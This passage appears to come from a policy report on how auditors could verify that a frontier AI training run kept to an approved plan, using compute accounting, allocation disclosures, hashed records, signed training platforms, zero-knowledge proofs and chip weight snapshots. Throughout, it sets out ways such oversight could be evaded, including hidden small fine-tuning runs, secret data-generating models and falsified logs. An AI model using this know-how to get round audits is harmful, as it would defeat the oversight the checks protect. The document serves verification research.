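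The team's speed figure explains the gap. Each chip processed 1,960 tokens a second, and at that speed 5.5 trillion tokens should take about 779,000 chip-hours. The stage took another 197,000 chip-hours, a fifth of the total. The reported days include crashes and other engineering problems, and the reported speed comes from the end of the stage, after the team had made improvements. The 41 per cent figure therefore describes the improved software running without interruptions. Averaged over the whole stage, the chips used only about 32 per cent of their peak on the model's necessary calculations.

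This is a believable account of an honest run, but at full speed, 197,000 chip-hours would also be enough to train on another 1.4 trillion tokens, a quarter of the declared total. Anyone who doubts the Olmo team can check its public logs. A closed developer would have to give the auditor a record of each crash and slowdown, and the auditor would have to check that these account for the lost hours.

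The two estimates for Beam agree more closely. Its 6,144 chips each had a peak of 2,250 teraFLOP/s and averaged 18 per cent utilisation while training. If we count only the 77 per cent of time spent on steps the team kept, the hardware estimate is 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, against 3.3 × 10²⁴ from the model. Without that adjustment, the hardware estimate would be about 40 per cent above the model-based one. The excluded time includes 1.7 days, or about 250,000 chip-hours, when Reflection used the cluster for other purposes.

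Over the full 21.9 days, Beam's chips put about 13 per cent of their peak compute into the finished model, less than half the Olmo figure. Utilisation varies too much between honest runs for an auditor to assume a normal value. Developers' own totals can also leave out failures and downtime. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open Swiss model with 70 billion parameters, puts the main run at around 6 million chip-hours without them. It estimates that a realistic repeat, with overheads, would take 90 days on 4,096 chips, or nearly 9 million chip-hours.

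This kind of reconciliation should catch a developer that doubled its training tokens or omitted a long stage. It won't catch a switch to forbidden data, because a hazardous biology text takes as much compute to process as a harmless text of the same length. It is also too imprecise to enforce the example's cap. With reinforcement learning included, the plan needs 1.264 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which leaves room to repeat only 3 per cent of pretraining. If pretraining ran for the same number of hours at 41.3 per cent utilisation instead of 40 per cent, the run would exceed the cap. That 1.3-point difference is smaller than the 2-point error in Nvidia's controlled tests. To enforce such a tight cap, the auditor would have to rely on a full count of training steps, including discarded ones, and use the hardware estimate to look for large omissions.

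### The European Commission's counting rules

The European Union already requires some developers to estimate training compute, because its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. The European Commission (2025) accepts either of the two calculations in its guidelines on the Act. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, presents the same two methods and points to the need for standard ones.

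Under the guidelines, an estimate should be accurate to within 30 per cent, in the developer's best judgement, and the developer must document its assumptions. The margin allows for the difficulty of estimating, for instance before training is complete. It is reasonable for deciding whether a model is near a threshold, but much too loose for checking a finished run against the example plan. Thirty per cent of 1.264 × 10²⁶ FLOP is enough to process nearly 16 trillion extra pretraining tokens, and after the run the developer should know its token count far more precisely than that.

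The choice of utilisation also has a large effect on the estimate. In a worked example for a model trained on H100s, the Commission's guidelines assume 50 per cent. Applying that figure to Olmo 3's chip-hours would give 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than 50 per cent above the model-based estimate. A footnote on long texts also appears to contain a mistake. It treats a model as large enough for the simple formula if its number of parameters is well above one twelfth of the text length, a test that practically any language model would pass. The original comparison used the model's width rather than its number of parameters.

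The guidelines are more useful on what to count:

| Count | Leave out |
|---|---|
| All computing that directly updates the model's weights | Recomputation to save memory |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples later discarded | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training models whose weights the developer merges into the final one | Training a parent model that the final one learns from by distillation |
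| Other work that contributes to the model's capabilities | Safety tests, failed experiments and training of reward models |

The guidelines count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. They don't mention rolled-back steps, which count toward the example plan's cap.

The treatment of distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another, could matter most. The K2 Team merged its experts' weights, so it would have to count their training. DeepSeek combined its experts by distillation, so on a literal reading it could leave their training out, even though they served the same purpose. A reviewer who cares about the skills that such experts pass on should make the cap explicitly include their training.

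## Accounting for computing outside the declared run

Even if the developer in the example accounts for all of its roughly 97 million chip-hours and stays under the cap, other chips may have contributed to the model. The developer could use a second model, secretly trained on the biology texts that the plan excludes, to write 10 billion tokens of answers for the fine-tuning data. Training on those answers would take 2.4 × 10²² FLOP, about 0.02 per cent of the declared total, and that total wouldn't include the second model's own training. The developer could also finish the run as planned and then fine-tune the weights elsewhere before releasing them.

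To rule this out, the auditor has to find out what all the developer's chips were doing. Chips are easier to account for than the other inputs to a model. Baker and colleagues compare the main inputs by how specialised they are and how much physical space they need, and high-end AI chips rate fairly high on both. Datasets and algorithms take up almost no space, while researchers and electricity have many other uses.

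### Where a run begins and ends

The reviewer and the developer first have to agree which computing belongs to the run. For the EU's compute threshold, Erben and colleagues suggest counting any computation that directly updates the final model's weights or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, and learning from it took about 10¹¹. The search counts as well as the learning, because the program's current skill determined which positions it produced. A total that covered only the learning would omit more than 99 per cent of the computing.

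Under the same test, data that could train any model doesn't count. That may be reasonable for a law that sorts models by size, but it would exclude the biology answers in the example. Erben and colleagues would also let developers skip detailed tracking of minor work totalling less than 20 per cent of training compute, unless the regulator asks for it. In the example, 20 per cent is 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about four times the compute used in the whole reinforcement learning stage.

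An approved plan could instead set a narrow boundary for the cap and a wider one for what the developer must declare. For the example, this might look like:

| Work | Does it count towards the cap? | What the developer declares |
|---|---|---|
| Preparatory experiments | No | Chip-hours, and any weights or data that the run reused |
| Synthetic data from another model | Yes, if the developer made it for this run | The other model, where it came from, and the number of tokens |
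| Distillation | Yes, including training a teacher model for this purpose | The teacher and its training records |
| Abandoned branches | Yes | The starting checkpoint, the steps and the reason for stopping |
| Work on rented chips | By the same rules as work on owned chips | The provider, the account and the billed hours |
| Fine-tuning after the planned run | Yes, and it needs an amendment | Every later version of the weights |

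Rented chips don't appear in the developer's own inventory, so they need separate attention. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how a cloud provider could apply the hardware formula to each customer's jobs, then check the total against the hours it billed. Customers could still split their work among several providers, so the providers would probably need to share information. Erben and colleagues expect some providers to resist in order to protect client confidentiality, and say it is unclear whether the AI Act authorizes regulators to obtain such data. A plan could avoid part of this problem by requiring the developer to let each provider confirm to the auditor what it billed, though that covers only the accounts the developer names.

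### Adding up the chips

In compute accounting, an auditor measures how much computing an organisation's chips did, or could have done, and checks how much of it the declared uses explain. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could prove that no forbidden run took place. If verified records of every job add up to the full capacity of the data centres, and none of the jobs contributed to a forbidden run, there was no capacity left for one. Real records never match capacity perfectly, so Scher and Thiergart require the operator to show only that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation.

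Suppose that the example's developer has 300,000 H100-class chips in all, and that the run occupies 100,000 of them for 40 days. The auditor would work through six steps:

1. **List the chips.** The auditor matches serial numbers against purchase and lease records, and counts the chips in at least some of the buildings.
2. **Measure capacity.** Over the 40 days, 300,000 chips provide about 290 million chip-hours. If the developer has several types of chip, the auditor converts them to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents.
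3. **Log every job.** Each entry gives the chips, the times, the person or program that started the job, and the code or model it ran.
4. **Classify the jobs.** Suppose the log gives 97 million chip-hours to the declared run, 120 million to serving customers and 45 million to other research.
5. **Estimate idle time.** Spare chips, repairs and racks not yet in service account for another 20 million. Idle chips leave no output to inspect, so the auditor should check this figure against electricity records.
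6. **Compare the sums.** The entries come to 282 million chip-hours, which leaves 8 million unexplained.

An honest developer could easily have a remainder of that size. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier first ask for clarification, then investigate the facility in question more intensively, and demand a shutdown only in extreme cases.

A small remainder isn't conclusive either, because the developer may have overstated how long its declared jobs needed. Baker and colleagues propose three ways to check. An auditor can calculate the fewest chip-hours that efficient software would have needed for the declared work. The auditor can also use physical measurements to estimate how many operations the chips performed, and limit how many extra operations to accept as recomputation. Or the auditor can check whether each job's pattern of power use or data traffic matches what such a job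 should produce. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, reports promising tests of a power-based check.

Basing the estimate on the fewest chip-hours a run could take can raise false alarms. At 56 per cent utilisation, the example's pretraining would take 60 million chip-hours. The developer achieved 40 per cent and used 84 million, so 24 million chip-hours really spent on pretraining would look suspicious. Baker and colleagues would instead use the utilisation that developers can achieve in practice, and perhaps help the developer to reach it.

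The auditor may not need to know what jobs some chips ran. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of perhaps 128, with links between groups too slow for large-scale training. The chips could still serve customers, and the auditor could, without reading any code, exclude them from a search for a large hidden run.

It is unclear how ready these methods are. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among what inspectors can verify today or in the near future. That seems right for chip-hours, the industry's usual billing unit. Operations are harder to verify because their number also depends on utilisation, which Baker and colleagues put anywhere from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent. They know of no simple way to deduce it, even with sensors.

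### Compute allocation disclosures

In November 2026, researchers at the AI Futures Project, a non-profit group, proposed that companies regularly report how they divide their compute among AI research, safety research and customers (Lifland, 2026, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*). Outside auditors would verify the reported uses and check that there were no unreported ones. The reports are meant to let companies show that they are slowing AI development, but the same records would help to check a training run against its plan.

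Lifland considers such disclosures necessary, or at least highly desirable, for rules such as approval before training runs, because limits on training require all compute to be verified. Lifland reports medium confidence in the overall argument.

A week later, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out how the system might work. A company would log the chip-hours, chip type and time window of every job, plus other details that depend on the kind of work:

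| Kind of job | Other details in the log |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner, code, datasets, the AI agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents that it started |
| Serving customers | Account, model, tokens, transcript, and whether the output feeds into training |
| Internal use of models | Account, model, tokens, transcript, whether the output feeds into training, and any research jobs launched |
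| Monitoring | Owner, model, tokens, transcript, and the jobs it monitors |

The log would omit transcripts where the company has promised not to retain the data. Storage should cost little. Baker and colleagues estimate that keeping usage data adds about 0.01 per cent or less to the cost of running a model on it. The field about feeding into training may be the most useful one for an auditor with an approved plan, because an accurate entry there would reveal the second model in the biology example.

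The company would then use AI and human reviewers to separate work that makes models more capable from work that doesn't. In Dean and Larsen's example, capabilities research takes 64 per cent of compute and serving customers takes 19 per cent. Another 2 per cent serves customers but also produces training data. Classifiers that detect misuse take 4 per cent, other research takes 4 per cent, and 7 per cent is idle.

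The company might publish these figures every two weeks, with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that a third-party auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects that it had classified as unrelated to capabilities, chosen at random with probability proportional to their compute. The auditor would verify the disclosure. Dean and Larsen want companies to disclose through a channel where false statements carry penalties, starting with the safety frameworks that California requires and moving later to something like financial reporting.

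A sample of thirty projects should be enough to find widespread mislabelling, provided that the auditor examines the jobs themselves as well as their descriptions. If 10 per cent of the compute in that category were mislabelled, the sample would have about a 96 per cent chance of including some of it. If only 1 per cent were mislabelled, the chance would fall to 26 per cent. For the 300,000-chip developer, that 1 per cent would be about 40,000 chip-hours in a fortnight.

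Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, which would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They are especially worried about compute missing from a company's books and capabilities work labelled as something else, both of which can happen without an outright lie. They also consider conspiracies inside a company that its leaders don't know about. They estimate that added auditing measures could keep the error around 6 per cent even under heavy pressure, but this is a forecast for a proposed system, not a measured error rate. In the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), they say they published quickly and aren't very confident in any particular detail.

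### Judgement and secrecy

One objection is that the categories depend on judgement. A company and its auditor could argue for weeks over whether a tool for finding bugs counts as safety or capabilities work. Dean and Larsen admit that they can't define capabilities work precisely. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also accept fuzzy boundaries, and would rather count some harmless work as capabilities work than miss work that speeds up AI progress.

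An auditor with an approved plan can ask the more factual question of whether anything the job produced reached the finished model. Petrie and colleagues propose secure processors that would issue a receipt for each intermediate result, so that an auditor could trace a model back to its random starting weights and add up the computing used along the way. This would require new hardware. Ordinary logs could record the same links if the developer noted which model generated each dataset and which earlier checkpoint each checkpoint came from, but a dishonest developer could falsify them. Auditors would still need to use judgement about preparatory experiments, because an experiment might change the model a great deal by showing the team which data mixture works best, without passing on any data or weights.

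Developers may also object that disclosure exposes their strategy. A rival could learn from the published shares how heavily a company was investing in research, and a sudden fall in idle chips might reveal that a large run had begun. Lifland responds that public release is desirable but less necessary than verification. For an approved plan, the developer could give the figures to the auditor in confidence, and the public might learn only whether they added up.

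The auditor would still need the detailed log. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that totals such as a model's training FLOP, or the split between training and use, are too coarse to rule out covert development. A company's reported split could be exactly right even if one of its research jobs was training on forbidden data.

### How much training fits inside the error

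*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) defines a compute threshold as the amount of compute above which a violation becomes possible. Accounting can rule out a violation only if its error is smaller than that threshold. Six per cent of the example run's 97 million chip-hours is 5.8 million chip-hours, which could deliver about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation. That is more than the run's reinforcement learning stage used and about two and a half times the compute used in Beam's pretraining.

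The margin would be larger for the whole company. Six per cent of 300,000 chips is 18,000, which could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP over the 40 days and 2.2 × 10²⁶ over a year, nearly twice what the example plan needs. The yearly figure pessimistically assumes that the whole error is hidden training and goes unnoticed all year. Still, an auditor should track the unexplained chip-hours from one report to the next, because a margin that looks harmless each fortnight could eventually add up to enough computing for a frontier-scale run.

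Accounting therefore limits how large and fast a hidden run can be. At this level of accuracy, a developer couldn't secretly repeat the example's pretraining in 40 days. But fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour with much less compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that Meta fine-tuned its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on demonstrations with about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 1 per cent of its pretraining compute. At 40 per cent utilisation, that would take about 246,000 chip-hours on the example's chips. More than 20 such jobs could fit within the 6 per cent margin for the declared run alone.

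A developer who wanted to change one behaviour might need far less computing. For the example model, training on 100,000 demonstrations of 1,000 tokens each would take 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 170 chip-hours. One of Scher and Thiergart's isolated groups of 128 chips could do this in about 80 minutes. To detect the job from its chip-hours, the auditor would need to account for the developer's 290 million chip-hours to better than one part in a million.

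Westover and Sheffield treat activities that need little compute as negligible, which makes sense if the aim is to slow the whole field, but not if it is to check a single plan. An auditor is unlikely to find a small job by adding up chip-hours, and would do better to check whether the declared run produced the released weights.

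## Making training records hard to alter

An auditor checking that the declared run produced the released weights depends mostly on records that the developer made and still holds. If someone changed those records after the run, the auditor could be comparing the plan with records altered to match it. Ordinary cryptography can expose nearly any later change at very little cost. It is much harder to show that the records were true when the developer made them.

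### What a run leaves behind

Practice varies between developers, but a large run typically leaves these records:

| Record | What it shows | What usually happens to it | Who can usually change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job-scheduler entries | Which chips each job held, when, and which account started it | Operators keep them for months, then summarise or delete them | Cluster administrators |
| Code commits | Each saved version of the training code, with an author and date | Teams keep them indefinitely | Engineers, unless the code server stops them rewriting history |
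| Configuration files | Model size, learning rate, data mixture, choice of grader | Teams save them with the run but may miss settings typed in at launch | The training team |
| Data-loader logs | Which text went into each batch, and in what order | Many teams save only a random seed and the current position | The training team |
| Loss curves | Prediction error at each step, with jumps and restarts | Teams keep them, though a restart may overwrite the abandoned stretch | The run's owner |
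| Checkpoints | The model at one moment | Teams delete most of them to save storage | Anyone who can write to the storage |
| Alerts | Crashes, hardware faults, sudden rises in the loss | Monitoring software drops them after weeks or months | Operators |
| Staff messages | Why people made a decision, and who knew about it | Some expire under the company's deletion policy | Their authors and administrators |

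Engineers keep most training records to run and repair the training, not to convince an outsider. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) notes that commercial training services such as Google Colab and AWS SageMaker produce no cryptographic evidence of which data and code a job used.

Losing the data-loader log would probably hamper an auditor more than losing any other record. The loader is the software that feeds batches to the chips. A seed and a position are enough to rebuild the list of batches only if the developer has also kept the dataset and the version of the loader used in the run.

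Comparing the records with one another can reveal some tampering. Suppose someone at the example developer trained on the excluded biology texts for a day, then cut that day out of the loss curve and restored the old settings file. The scheduler's records would still show 100,000 busy chips, and there would still be about 29 recorded interruptions from that day. To hide the day, the person would have to change records that several teams hold. If one administrator can edit all of them, this protection largely disappears.

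A sensible first step is to copy each record, as soon as the software writes it, to storage where nobody can change or delete it before a set date. Clinical trials have long used audit trails that show who changed an entry and when. AI agents now run much of the research at frontier developers, so they must also be unable to change or delete the copies.

### Fingerprints and hash trees

If the developer doesn't want to hand over all these files during the run, it can submit fingerprints of them instead. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of data, the fingerprint, which is 32 bytes long for the common function SHA-256. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. Nobody can work back from the fingerprint to the file either, unless the file is so predictable that they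 can find it by hashing guesses. The developer can prevent such guessing by adding a secret random number to the file before hashing it. Submitting a fingerprint early, so that any later change to the file can be detected, is called a hash commitment.

A hash tree combines many fingerprints into one. Before training starts, the example's developer could build a tree from four files:

- **P** = hash(plan), **C** = hash(code), **D** = hash(data list), **S** = hash(settings)
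- **Left** = hash(P, C) and **Right** = hash(D, S)
- **Root** = hash(Left, Right)

The developer lodges only the root. Months later, the auditor asks to see the data list, and the developer hands it over with S and Left. The auditor hashes the list to get D, combines D with S to get Right, and combines Left with Right to get the root. If the result equals the lodged root, the list is the one the developer had at the start. The auditor learns nothing about the code or the settings.

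Doubling the number of files adds only one more fingerprint to each answer. A tree over the 18.71 billion documents that Marin started with would have 35 levels, so the developer could show that one document was in the collection by sending the document and 1,120 bytes of fingerprints.

The developer would then keep lodging fingerprints as the run proceeds:

| When | What the developer lodges |
|---|---|
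| Before the first step | The root for the plan, code, data list and settings |
| After every 500 billion tokens | A checkpoint, and all the logs since the last one |
| At each amendment | The old and new files, the reason and the training step |
| At the testing pause | The checkpoint and the test report |
| At the end | The final weights |

Each entry should include the fingerprint of the one before, so that nobody can remove or reorder entries unnoticed. The entries also need dates that the developer can't choose. The auditor can note when each fingerprint arrived, or an outside timestamping service can add the time and sign the result. A timestamp shows that a file existed by a certain moment, but the file could be much older. If the auditor needs to know that a test was recent, the developer can include in the test report a random number the auditor issued that morning.

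A developer could lodge fingerprints of several different logs and later reveal whichever log looks best, so the schedule should allow exactly one entry for each record and period. A fingerprint is also useless once the file it was made from is gone. The K2 Team routinely deleted checkpoints, so most of them could not have been checked against fingerprints later. The plan therefore has to require the developer to keep the files. A full checkpoint for a model with 400 billion weights takes about 4.8 terabytes if the developer stores each weight and two optimiser values at four bytes apiece. A hundred checkpoints, one for each 500 billion tokens, would fill 480 terabytes, which would cost little compared with 100,000 chips.

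### Unchanged is not the same as true

A matching fingerprint proves that a record hasn't changed since the developer lodged it, but not that the record was accurate. A developer could train on one dataset, write a log that names another, and lodge the false log on schedule. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a June 2026 proposal by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, warns that without an independent witness, a developer could lodge consistent fingerprints for computing that never took place. Fingerprints also don't reveal what the developer left out, such as the second model that secretly wrote fine-tuning data.

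Early commitment still makes lying harder, because the developer has to invent false records during the run, before it knows which ones the auditor will ask for. Those records also have to agree with bills, alerts and other evidence that the developer may not control. Early commitment also stops a team from going back in week ten to hide an honest mistake it made in week two.

Fingerprints can also catch honest mistakes while there is time to fix them. If the loader hashes each file when reading it and compares the result with the approved data list, a wrong or outdated file will trigger an alert on the first day. This comparison would have caught the outdated copy behind Marin's leaked test questions, if the team had made the approved list from the corrected version.

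### A platform that signs each training job

AIBoMGen takes the record-keeping away from the developer. Its output is a signed bill of materials, an inventory of what went into a model and what came out. Vandendriessche and colleagues built a working version, which handles a job as follows:

1. An engineer uploads a dataset, a model and the training settings through a restricted interface. The engineer can't run any other code on the platform.
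2. A scheduler passes the job to a worker, which downloads the files into an isolated software environment.
3. The worker runs one of the approved training procedures and records the settings, the software versions and the resources used.
4. When training ends, the worker hashes every input and output, including the dataset, the finished model and the logs.
5. It puts the fingerprints into a record and signs it with the platform's private key, then makes and signs the bill of materials, which points to that record.
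6. It uploads everything to storage that only the platform can write to.

A verifier with the platform's public key can check the signatures, then hash any file and compare the hash with the record. In the team's tests, the platform reliably detected unauthorised changes to the files.

Making the bill took 0.35 to 0.39 seconds on average, which was 3 per cent of the shortest training runs (13 seconds) and less than 0.2 per cent of the longest (just under four minutes). These were tiny jobs run on one machine with a consumer graphics chip, and the platform handles only classification and regression on tables and images. Larger files take longer to hash, so the overhead at frontier scale would be minutes or hours of processor time. At an assumed gigabyte a second, one processor core would need 80 minutes to hash a 4.8-terabyte checkpoint, although a hash tree lets many cores share the work.

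The restriction on custom code is a bigger obstacle. AIBoMGen's record of a job can be trusted because the engineer can't run custom code, but frontier developers write their own training software and change it during the run. The example run would also restart about 1,200 times in six weeks, and the team hasn't yet linked the bills from successive jobs into one history. A future version might allow custom code inside protected hardware that signs a record of what it ran.

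The platform also doesn't check what the data contains. A dataset of hazardous biology texts in the right format would get a valid signature, and the auditor would have to notice that its fingerprint wasn't on the approved list. Anyone who stole the signing key could forge the whole record. Still, having a party other than the developer watch the job and sign the result protects against false logs better than any record the developer could submit alone.

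### Proving the computation itself

A zero-knowledge proof would give the auditor mathematical evidence that a computation followed the declared rules without revealing the data or weights, so the developer would not need a trusted observer.

An auditor can check a computation without repeating it. Neural networks mostly multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. Suppose the developer says that A × B = C, where each matrix has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. The auditor can pick a random column of 1,000 numbers, r, and compare A × (B × r) with C × r. If C is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ. This check takes three million multiplications of individual numbers, while recomputing A × B takes a billion. Proof systems run similar checks on values that the developer has committed to but not revealed, and link the checks so that the output of each operation is the input to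 the next.

Applying this to training could give an auditor nearly everything the example plan calls for. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof for a low-compute form of fine-tuning. The proof should fail if the developer swaps in a forbidden sample, skips or reorders an update, or changes a setting. With ZkAudit, an earlier system that *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) surveys, the developer commits to its dataset and weights and proves that training on the dataset produced the weights. Auditors can later ask questions about the model or the data, which in principle could include how many documents fail the biology test.

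Proofs of training are hard to produce for large models and long runs. A proof of inference, the ordinary use of a model, covers only the forward calculation, but a proof of training must also cover the backward calculation and the optimiser's update for every step. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that one system, Kaizen, took about 15 minutes to prove each training step of VGG-11, a small image-recognition network. The largest training proof that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list involved a language model with 13 billion parameters. It took about 250 seconds and covered a single step of LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. At the same rate, proving the largest K2-Horizon model's 450,000 pretraining steps one after another would take more than three and a half years, even though each of those steps updated the whole model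 rather than a small add-on.

Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by having the developer prove how well the finished checkpoint predicts test texts. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the texts. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. This time doesn't depend on the length of the training run, because the proof doesn't cover the training. An auditor could learn that the model predicts hazardous biology texts badly, but not whether such texts were in the training data.

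### FlashProve and the present cost of a proof

Proofs of inference have improved quickly. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, a prototype that lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that this model produced a given response. The company suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development.

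Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active. According to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026), one H100 proved about 110 tokens a second, and proving took 70 to 95 times as much chip time as running the model normally. Researchers had proved this model's output only once before, taking 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve would prove the same number in about nine seconds, more than 5,000 times faster, though the hardware may have differed.

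The auditor does only a small part of the work. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the provider takes about 39 minutes to commit to the weights, once per model, and that checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on ordinary processors. The team also wrote a machine-checked proof that the protocol is secure, but doesn't guarantee that the paper, the formal version of the protocol and the running code all match.

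If the developer in the example filed a commitment to the final weights, a FlashProve proof would show whether the model answering customers still uses those weights or was fine-tuned afterwards. It wouldn't show how the developer trained those weights. A domestic auditor with access to the servers could instead hash the weights there, which takes far less computation, so these proofs matter most where the auditor can't access the servers or the developer won't show its files.

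Proving a whole training run is infeasible with this much overhead. Even if the overhead were no higher for training than for inference, proving the example's pretraining would take 70 to 95 times as much compute as the pretraining itself, or 6 to 8 billion chip-hours. That would occupy all 100,000 chips for roughly seven to nine years.

### Sampling a frontier run

Proving only a sample of the computation can save time. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the prover commits to a hash tree over a model's intermediate results and reveals only randomly chosen entries. On models that included Llama-2-7B, this cut proving time from minutes to milliseconds.

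Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a similar scheme for frontier pretraining. Before the run, the developer would publish a fingerprint of the training procedure, the dataset and the starting weights. The auditor would pick random items from the dataset, and the developer would train on them for one step and prove that it had followed the procedure. During the run, the chips would hash six intermediate results per layer at every step. A device belonging to the auditor would hash the traffic between servers, providing an independent record that ordinary commitments lack. The auditor would later choose steps and entries at random, and the developer would recompute those steps and prove that the chosen entries were correct.

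The proofs could also carry a running total of FLOP and fail if the total exceeded a declared cap. Promises about data would be harder to verify, because only a sample of documents would be checked, and a sample can't confirm that particular data was excluded. Checking a sample of training steps could also miss alterations. If the example's batches were as large as K2-Horizon's, pretraining would take about 1.5 million steps, and an auditor who checked 1,000 of them would have only about a 7 per cent chance of finding any of 100 altered steps.

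The proposal estimates that it would add a single-digit percentage to the cost of training, although its table gives a range of about 2 to 10 per cent. It cites an estimate from Baker and colleagues that existing methods would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. Most of the proposal's added cost comes from making the chips give exactly the same result every time, which the developer needs in order to reproduce the values it hashed. The figure for this part comes from a model with 7 billion parameters on eight chips, so it is weak evidence for the cost of a run on 100,000. The added cost would be considerably higher for one common way of splitting a model across chips until somebody writes new software for it.

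The plan also doesn't yet cover a lot of what frontier developers now do, including reinforcement learning, training across several data centres and mixture-of-experts models such as Beam.

The team estimates that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, and lists thirteen open problems. It considers the riskiest to be producing a zero-knowledge proof of the backward calculation at a useful scale, because failure there would mean redesigning the protocol. The team says nobody has demonstrated such a proof for a million parameters or more. This seems to conflict with the larger systems it lists, unless it means proofs in the chips' own arithmetic. Those systems first convert the model to whole-number arithmetic, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed. FlashProve's speed suggests the work could take less than 36 months, but FlashProve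 covers only the forward calculation.

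## Evidence from the chips and the data centre

To catch a false log that the developer submitted on time, the auditor needs evidence that the training team didn't write. This can come from the chips and from the cables that bring them data and power. Such evidence is better for establishing that a chip was training than for identifying the training data.

### Snapshots of the weights

Shavit proposed that chips keep a sparse record of their own work. During training, each chip holds a piece of the model, called a shard, and updates it at every step. The record would work as follows:

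1. At random moments, the chip's firmware (the low-level software that controls the hardware) briefly freezes the chip and copies the shard to the developer's storage.
2. The firmware hashes the shard. It either keeps the fingerprint in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server that the auditor trusts.
3. The developer keeps a training transcript for each run, made up of the data in order, the code, the settings, the random seeds and the checkpoints.
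4. An inspector picks chips at random from a register of everything the developer owns. For each one, the inspector checks the serial number, reads the stored fingerprints and looks for signs of tampering.
5. For each fingerprint, the developer must produce the matching shard and a transcript that accounts for it.

The moments have to be random because a developer who knew the schedule could swap in other weights just beforehand. The method relies on the difficulty of inventing a different training run that ends in exactly the same weights. Shavit thinks it plausible, though unproven, that nobody could easily do this, because a shard contains millions or billions of values.

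Suppose the developer in the example secretly trains its second model on chips that it reports as serving customers. Those chips should hold the weights of the model that customers use. If an inspector finds a fingerprint that doesn't match those weights, the developer can only refuse to explain it, hand over the real transcript, or invent one. The auditor can test an invented transcript by re-running parts of it.

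Firmware can enforce rules of this kind. Shavit notes that Nvidia used it to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics chips. But weight snapshots remain a proposal, and the firmware would need to locate the weights in memory. Baker and colleagues list locating them as an open problem when the developer may be trying to disguise them. Shavit also found no simple way for a chip to distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would need exemptions.

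### How many chips to inspect

The auditor needs only one snapshot from a forbidden run, so a fairly small sample of chips can be enough. Shavit gives this formula for the number to inspect in each monitoring period:

**s ≥ [log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − q)] × (Tₘ ÷ T)**

**q = [H ÷ (a × T × C)] × (1 − e^(−f × Tₘ))**

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| s | Chips to inspect in each monitoring period |
| p | The chance of detection that the auditor wants |
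| q | The chance that inspecting one random chip finds a relevant snapshot |
| H | Size of the run, in FLOP |
| a | FLOP that one chip can perform in a day |
| T, Tₘ | Length of the run and of the monitoring period, in days |
| C | Chips that the developer owns |
| f | Average snapshots per chip per day |

Finishing the run in time takes at least H ÷ (a × T) chips. Dividing that number by C gives the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part. The last bracket is the chance that a participating chip saved at least one snapshot. If one inspection succeeds with probability q, then s inspections all fail with probability (1 − q)ˢ, and the formula gives the smallest s that makes this probability low enough.

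One of Shavit's cases is very close to the example plan. An inspector would check about 60 chips a year to have a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP by an owner of 100,000 chips. This assumes H100s working at full speed, a 30-day run and one snapshot per chip every ten days on average. The run would need at least 49,000 of the chips, so almost half the chips the inspector picked would have been used in it. Shavit's formula gives about 45 chips a year with monthly monitoring, so the published figure is conservative. Shavit expects an inspector to manage at least 1,000 chips a year, so either number would take one person a few weeks.

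The guarantee covers only runs of at least 2H, or 2.54 × 10²⁶ FLOP here, because a snapshot from the first half of a run doesn't prove a violation if the developer could still have stopped at the limit. To catch a run that ended at 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the auditor would have to halve H, and the formula would then give about 106 inspections a year. This restriction matters for rules that limit the size of a run. If a secret run used forbidden data from the first step, every snapshot would be evidence of a violation.

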